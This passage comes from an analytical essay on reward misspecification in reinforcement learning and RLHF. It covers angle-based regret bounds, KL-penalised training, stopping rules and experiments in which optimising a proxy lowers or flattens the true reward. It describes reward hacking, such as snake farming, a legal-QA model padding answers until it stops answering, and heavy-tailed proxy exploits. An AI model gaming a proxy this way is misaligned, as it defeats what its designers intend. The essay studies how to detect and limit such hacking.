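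The argument is valid, and the thin triangle doesn't contradict it. The proxy and true returns agree for A and C and differ by 3 for B. Lowering every proxy return by 1.5, which changes no preferences, leaves an error of 1.5 for each action. The guarantee is then 2 × 1.5 = 3, which equals the bound from the angle and the diameter and is just as uninformative.

The triangle does contradict the slogan. The random policy takes B in a third of all episodes, and about 97 percent of its discounted steps are in the permanent state, so the agent doesn't have to leave any regime that the designers have seen. The proxy's reward is never wrong by more than 0.03 on any single step, but the error adds up over many steps. This is a failure of approximation in Wentworth's own sense, since the utility of the whole outcome is wrong. An easy remedy in this case is to compare total returns over a few complete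 episodes, which would reveal the problem at once. Designers who checked only individual steps would probably miss it.

Another reader on the forum, who was sceptical that the geometry describes real training, quoted a bound that links errors on single steps to regret:

regret ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × largest error in the reward of any state

This is Wentworth's argument with ε equal to the largest possible accumulated error. The reader called the bound "horrible". For the triangle it is 6.1, three times the range of true return.

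Wentworth's objection is much stronger against the assumption that designers can supply a bound on the angle. An example with one state and three actions shows this. The agent can hunt snakes, do nothing, or farm snakes, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The proxy counts dead snakes and gives rewards of 1, 0 and 3. The projected angle is 131 degrees, so the geometry can represent the failure, and with a bound that large the only safe choice is to stay at the starting policy. But people who had seen only hunting and idleness would report an angle of zero, like the experts who judged only state X of the square, and the stopping rule would then let the agent farm snakes.

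### Which state-action pairs should count

In replying to Wentworth's objection, the co-author accepted most of it and pointed out that the angle weights all states and actions equally. If similarity is judged only on one policy's behaviour, such as killing snakes honestly, it disappears as optimisation changes the policy, whereas the angle takes snake farming into account from the start. The co-author concluded that the results are mainly useful for training methods, such as the refinement algorithm, that can estimate the angle and update it as the proxy is optimised.

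A reader in the same exchange found equal weights strange. If most state-action pairs almost never occur, two rewards could be nearly parallel because they agree on those pairs, yet disagree on the few that matter. The reader argued that two rewards are close only if they give similar expected utilities under the true distribution of future trajectories. The co-author answered that equal weights follow naturally from the mathematics. They also require the rewards to agree across most states and actions, so they capture something about generalisation.

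The thin triangle supports the reader's suspicion, though the neglected state there occurs constantly. The permanent state is one of four entries, and equal weighting treats it as no more important than action A, even though an agent that takes B visits it 99 times. If we instead weight each state-action pair by how often the current policy visits it, in both the projection and the dot product, the angle at the random policy is 24 degrees instead of 2.5, which is a much better warning.

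Weighting by visits has the opposite weakness. The angle falls to 3.5 degrees if the current policy takes B in one episode out of a hundred, to 1.1 degrees at one in a thousand, and towards zero as B disappears. But the policy that maximises the proxy always takes B. A designer who started from a cautious policy would see the proxy agree almost perfectly with the true reward just before training moved the policy towards B. This is the snake problem again, and here the co-author is right to defend equal weights.

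A measure based on returns avoids both weaknesses. Divide each reward by the range of its return over all policies, and define the distance between the two rewards as the range of the difference. The distance is 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike and 2 for opposite rewards. The proof of the regret bound still works with this distance, and it gives

regret / range ≤ distance

with no constant that depends on the polytope. In the triangle the distance is 1.5, so the proxy no longer looks nearly perfect. The difficulty is that the designers would have to find the policies on which the two returns disagree most, and then learn the true return of those policies, one of which might be a snake farm.

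## Language models and what can be measured at scale

The choice of weights matters even more for a language model, because almost everything it could write is gibberish. For a fixed prompt, we can treat each complete answer as a single action. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and answers of 256 tokens, there are about 10¹²⁰³ possible answers. This number is finite, so the earlier definitions still apply. The policy polytope is a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, with one corner for each answer. A policy's coordinates are the probabilities it gives to the answers.

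For a single decision, the cosine of the projected angle equals the correlation between the two rewards across all possible answers, each counted once. Almost all of these answers are gibberish that a trained model hardly ever writes. Designers could easily estimate the correlation by scoring random strings of tokens under both rewards, but the estimate would only show how closely the two rewards agree on gibberish. To get a useful angle, they have to weight each answer by how likely the model is to give it.

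### How fast the true return changes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, designers usually start from a model π₀ that already writes well and penalise training for moving away from it. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the trained model π gives. If the penalty has weight 1/λ, training maximises

J1(π) − (1/λ) × KL(π, π₀)

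At the maximum, no small shift of probability from one answer to another can help, so R1(y) − (1/λ) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Therefore

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(λR1(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives this formula with λ standing for the weight of the penalty, so his λ is the inverse of the one used here. As λ grows from zero, the policy moves away from the starting model and towards the answer with the highest proxy reward. Like the earlier maximum-entropy path, this one never touches a new wall.

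To find out what happens to the true return, take the logarithm of π(y) and differentiate. The term λR1(y) grows at the rate R1(y), and log Z grows at the rate J1, the current average of the proxy. The probability of y therefore changes at the rate π(y) × (R1(y) − J1). Multiplying by the true reward and adding up over all answers gives

dJ0/dλ = Σ π(y) (R1(y) − J1) R0(y) = Cov(R0, R1)

The true return changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the true and proxy rewards under the current policy. Likewise, the proxy return changes at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy reward, which is never negative, so the proxy return never falls.

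A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and a correlation is the cosine of an angle. The true return rises while the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees and falls when it is above. At the uniformly random policy, this angle is the projected angle. At any other policy, it is calculated with each answer weighted by its current probability.

In the earlier picture, the angle between the two rewards is fixed and the path turns at walls. If we also weight distances by the current probabilities, the penalised path always follows the proxy's direction, and only the angle changes. The true reward can therefore start to fall anywhere in the simplex.

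With many prompts, the rate is the average of the covariances within each prompt. Agreement *between* prompts contributes nothing, since training can't change which prompts people send. A reward model might correctly score all answers to easy questions higher than all answers to hard ones, but rank the answers to each question in reverse order. The two rewards could then be strongly correlated in a pooled sample, even though training would lower the true return from the first step.

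### Three answers

Gans warns that training on a learned reward can amplify its errors. Three possible answers are enough to show how:

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The proxy ranks A above B, which is correct, but it puts C slightly ahead of both, and C is the worst answer. The formula for π(y) gives this path:

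| λ | A | B | C | Proxy return | True return | Weighted angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 29° |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 45° |
| 28.6 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 90° |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 179° |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.639 | 0.429 | 180° |

At first, training mainly replaces B with A, which both rewards favour over B. By λ = 28.6, B has almost disappeared, so replacing it can add little more to the true return. C keeps growing, but slowly, because its proxy reward is only 0.02 above A's. From then on, the covariance between the two rewards is negative and the true return falls towards 0.4, dropping below its starting value at about λ = 121. All three probabilities are still positive when the fall begins.

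The projected angle between these two rewards is exactly 90 degrees. Steepest ascent in ordinary distance would leave the true return at 0.743 until B's probability reached zero, and then lower it to 0.4. Penalised training does much better because it changes the probability of a rare answer slowly. But the same kind of training did worse than steepest ascent in the earlier process where X occurs three times as often as Y, so neither is safer in general.

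Gans considers leaving the model unchanged and choosing among its answers instead. He proves that this is better than strongly optimised training when the designers' objective may change, but he assumes a selector that knows the current objective and always finds the best answer for it. A selector that only has the proxy can lower the true reward by optimising too strongly, just as training can. If it keeps the answer with the highest proxy reward, the expected true reward peaks at 0.844 with four answers to choose from and drops to 0.47 with a hundred.

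### What the stopping rule would need

Karwowski and colleagues did not apply the stopping rule to a language model in any of their experiments. To do so, designers would need the occupancy measures of successive checkpoints, the distances between them, and a bound on the angle.

For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, the occupancy measure is the easiest of the three to estimate, because there is no environment to explore and the model supplies the probability of any answer. Averaging log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over a few thousand sampled answers gives a good estimate of the KL divergence. Ordinary distance is harder to estimate because it depends on the squares of the probabilities. Almost every long answer has a tiny probability, so a few very likely answers dominate the sum, and a sample may miss them.

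Ordinary distance is the wrong choice for the same reason as the unweighted angle. In the three-answer example, a valid bound on the projected angle is at least 90 degrees, and the first step of penalised training is 34 degrees from the proxy's direction. The rule would stop training before the first step and prevent the rise from 0.743 to 0.862.

A theorem in *Correlated Proxies* points to a better version. It starts from r, the correlation between the two rewards on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the starting model. If σ0 and σ1 are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards on that behaviour, then for any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

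(gain in J0) / σ0 ≥ (1/r) × [ (gain in J1) / σ1 − √(1 − r²) × √χ² ]

where χ² is the sum of (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y) over all answers. To prove it, split the standardised proxy into r times the standardised true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The new policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ².

The right side is positive when

(gain in J1) / √χ² > √(1 − r²) × σ1

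This is the test of Karwowski and colleagues with different weights. The correlation r is the cosine of the weighted angle, so √(1 − r²) is its sine. The distance √χ² gives more weight to changes in answers that were unlikely at the start, and σ1 replaces the length of the projected proxy. One can also apply the test from one checkpoint to the next, keeping the weighting based on the starting model throughout. In the three-answer example, with the correct angle of 29 degrees, this version stops training exactly at the peak of the true reward.

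The weighted rule would still be very cautious in a large model. If the two rewards follow a joint normal distribution under the starting model, with a correlation of 0.9, the true return rises throughout training. But the test fails once the average proxy reward has risen by about one standard deviation, which is roughly the gain from choosing the best of four sampled answers. This caution would protect against candidate true rewards that agree with the proxy just as well on ordinary answers but give low scores to the unusual answers that training favours.

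### Estimating the angle

The angle takes the most work to measure because someone has to judge the true reward, but the sampling is simple. For each prompt, one samples two answers, multiplies the difference in their true rewards by the difference in their proxy rewards, and halves the result. The average over many prompts is an unbiased estimate of the covariance that determines whether the true return is rising. *Correlated Proxies* defines r over all prompts pooled together, which can make a proxy look better than it is. Comparing answers to the same prompt avoids this problem, as would subtracting each prompt's average reward before computing r.

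Rare answers are a harder problem because a sample can miss them. A sample of 100 answers from the starting model has a 13 percent chance of not including C. The designers would then see only A and B, on which the rewards agree perfectly, and would estimate an angle of zero, like the experts who judged only state X of the square. If C had started with a probability of one in a million, even a sample of 10,000 answers would miss it 99 percent of the time.

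Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the point where the true reward begins to fall cannot be located in advance, and conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems. The three-answer example supports the first claim when C is rare. If C starts at one in a million, with A and B sharing the rest equally, the true return peaks at about λ = 91, when C's probability is still only about 12 in a million, so nobody would notice the peak. But designers can sample again as training proceeds. By the time C makes up 1 percent of answers and is easy to find, the true return is 0.895, barely below its highest value of 0.9. Regular checks can therefore limit the loss without locating the peak, as long as the judges recognise C as bad and a single C does no great harm. If either condition fails, the argument for a limit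 set in advance is much stronger.

### Agents that take many steps

Once a model uses tools or holds long conversations, its own probabilities are no longer enough to compute the χ² divergence between occupancy measures, because how often it reaches a situation also depends on how the tools and people respond. *Correlated Proxies* describes a way to estimate this divergence without a model of the environment. A second neural network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the current policy's situations and actions from the base policy's. If the discriminator is perfect, its output d(s, a) is the logarithm of the current policy's occupancy measure divided by the base policy's, and the divergence is the average of e^d − 1 over the current policy's behaviour. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy, with a penalty on situations and actions where d is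 large.

The estimate requires a second network, the discriminator, and fresh samples from both policies. It is least reliable in situations that the base policy rarely reaches, because the discriminator has few examples of them, and these are the situations where the estimate matters most.

Penalising changes in occupancy measures instead of action probabilities can help a lot when actions have delayed effects. In a simulator where the agent doses insulin for diabetic patients, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in behaviour, but it leads to very different glucose levels. The true return, in thousands, was −72.6 for the base policy and −599.0 after training on the proxy without a penalty. It was −74.8 with a χ² penalty on action probabilities and −47.6 with the same penalty on occupancy measures.

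For chatbots that answer once, the two kinds of penalty coincide. In the chatbot experiment, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The true return was 16.37 for the starting model and 9.16 after training without a penalty. The best χ² penalty gave 16.94 and the best KL penalty gave 16.81, so using a penalty mattered far more than whether it was χ² or KL. The researchers chose the best strength for each penalty using the true reward, which designers outside an experiment could not do.

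### Does language-model training resemble this picture?

The forum reader who doubted the resemblance called the geometric explanation "a really cool insight". This reader had proved theorems about power-seeking with the same visit counts, and quoted the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in the discussion. But because of the doubt, the reader concluded that the paper could not show that walls cause Goodharting in the systems people care about.

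The objection holds for the path, as the earlier example with overlapping features showed. The covariance formula has the same weakness, since it assumes that training reaches the best policy for each strength of penalty. A small step of ordinary gradient ascent on the proxy raises the true return exactly when the gradients of the two returns with respect to the model's parameters are less than 90 degrees apart. This angle can differ from both the projected angle and the weighted one.

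The rest of the geometry still applies whatever the training method, because returns are still linear in the occupancy measure and the polytope still has boundaries. Another reader objected that a practical proxy is a highly nonlinear function of a compressed description of the world. This makes the proxy's errors hard to predict, but returns are still linear in the occupancy measure because the proxy assigns one number to each complete answer.

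### Curves from real models

The first measurements on language models showed the same rise and fall. In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained language models against learned reward models and observed this pattern as the models moved further from their starting point in KL divergence. It now appears in textbook material such as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*. The covariance formula can explain this curve without walls, as it does for the three answers.

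A newer experiment produced a different curve. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was correct. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for no answer. During training, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero.

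The formula predicts a flat curve when the two rewards are uncorrelated, and Sahoo and Shenk measured roughly that. The rolling correlation between the rewards stayed near zero and ended at −0.02, although it mixes different questions and so is not quite the covariance in the formula. They describe the result as the same qualitative trade-off that Gao and colleagues found, but the true reward logged in training does not rise early on.

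On 320 test questions, the share of correct answers fell from 50 percent to 7.2 percent because the model mostly stopped answering. It gave a properly formatted answer 90 percent of the time before training and 10.9 percent afterwards. The true reward barely changed because the original model was close to guessing, and guesses average about zero, the same score as no answer. Calculated from the reported rates, the true reward on these questions fell only from 0.10 to 0.03. If no answer counted as a wrong answer, it would have fallen from 0 to −0.86. The way a study's true reward scores a single kind of behaviour can therefore determine whether the study finds a flat curve or a steep fall.

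Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal response to their proxy, provided that an answer line doesn't affect the features the proxy counts. Judging by their training logs, though, the missing answers probably had a simpler cause. The proxy kept rewarding length beyond the limit of 256 tokens, and responses grew from an average of 136 tokens to about 250. The limit then cut off the final line, where the model was supposed to write "yes" or "no". As at the wall in the square, the conflict between the proxy and the true reward became serious only when an easy way of raising the proxy ran out. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing itself, and that testing it with a higher limit would settle this.

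Even with a KL penalty, optimising a proxy can leave the true reward flat. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward and no more true reward than the starting model. Suppose one answer has a starting probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ and a proxy reward of 10,000. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds 10 to the proxy return at a KL divergence of only about 0.09. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true return changes by at most 0.001. Sampling from the starting model wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would practically never produce this answer. The researchers found that the tails of existing reward models were consistent with light-tailed errors, for which a KL penalty does help, but they expect that future sources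 of reward may be heavy-tailed.
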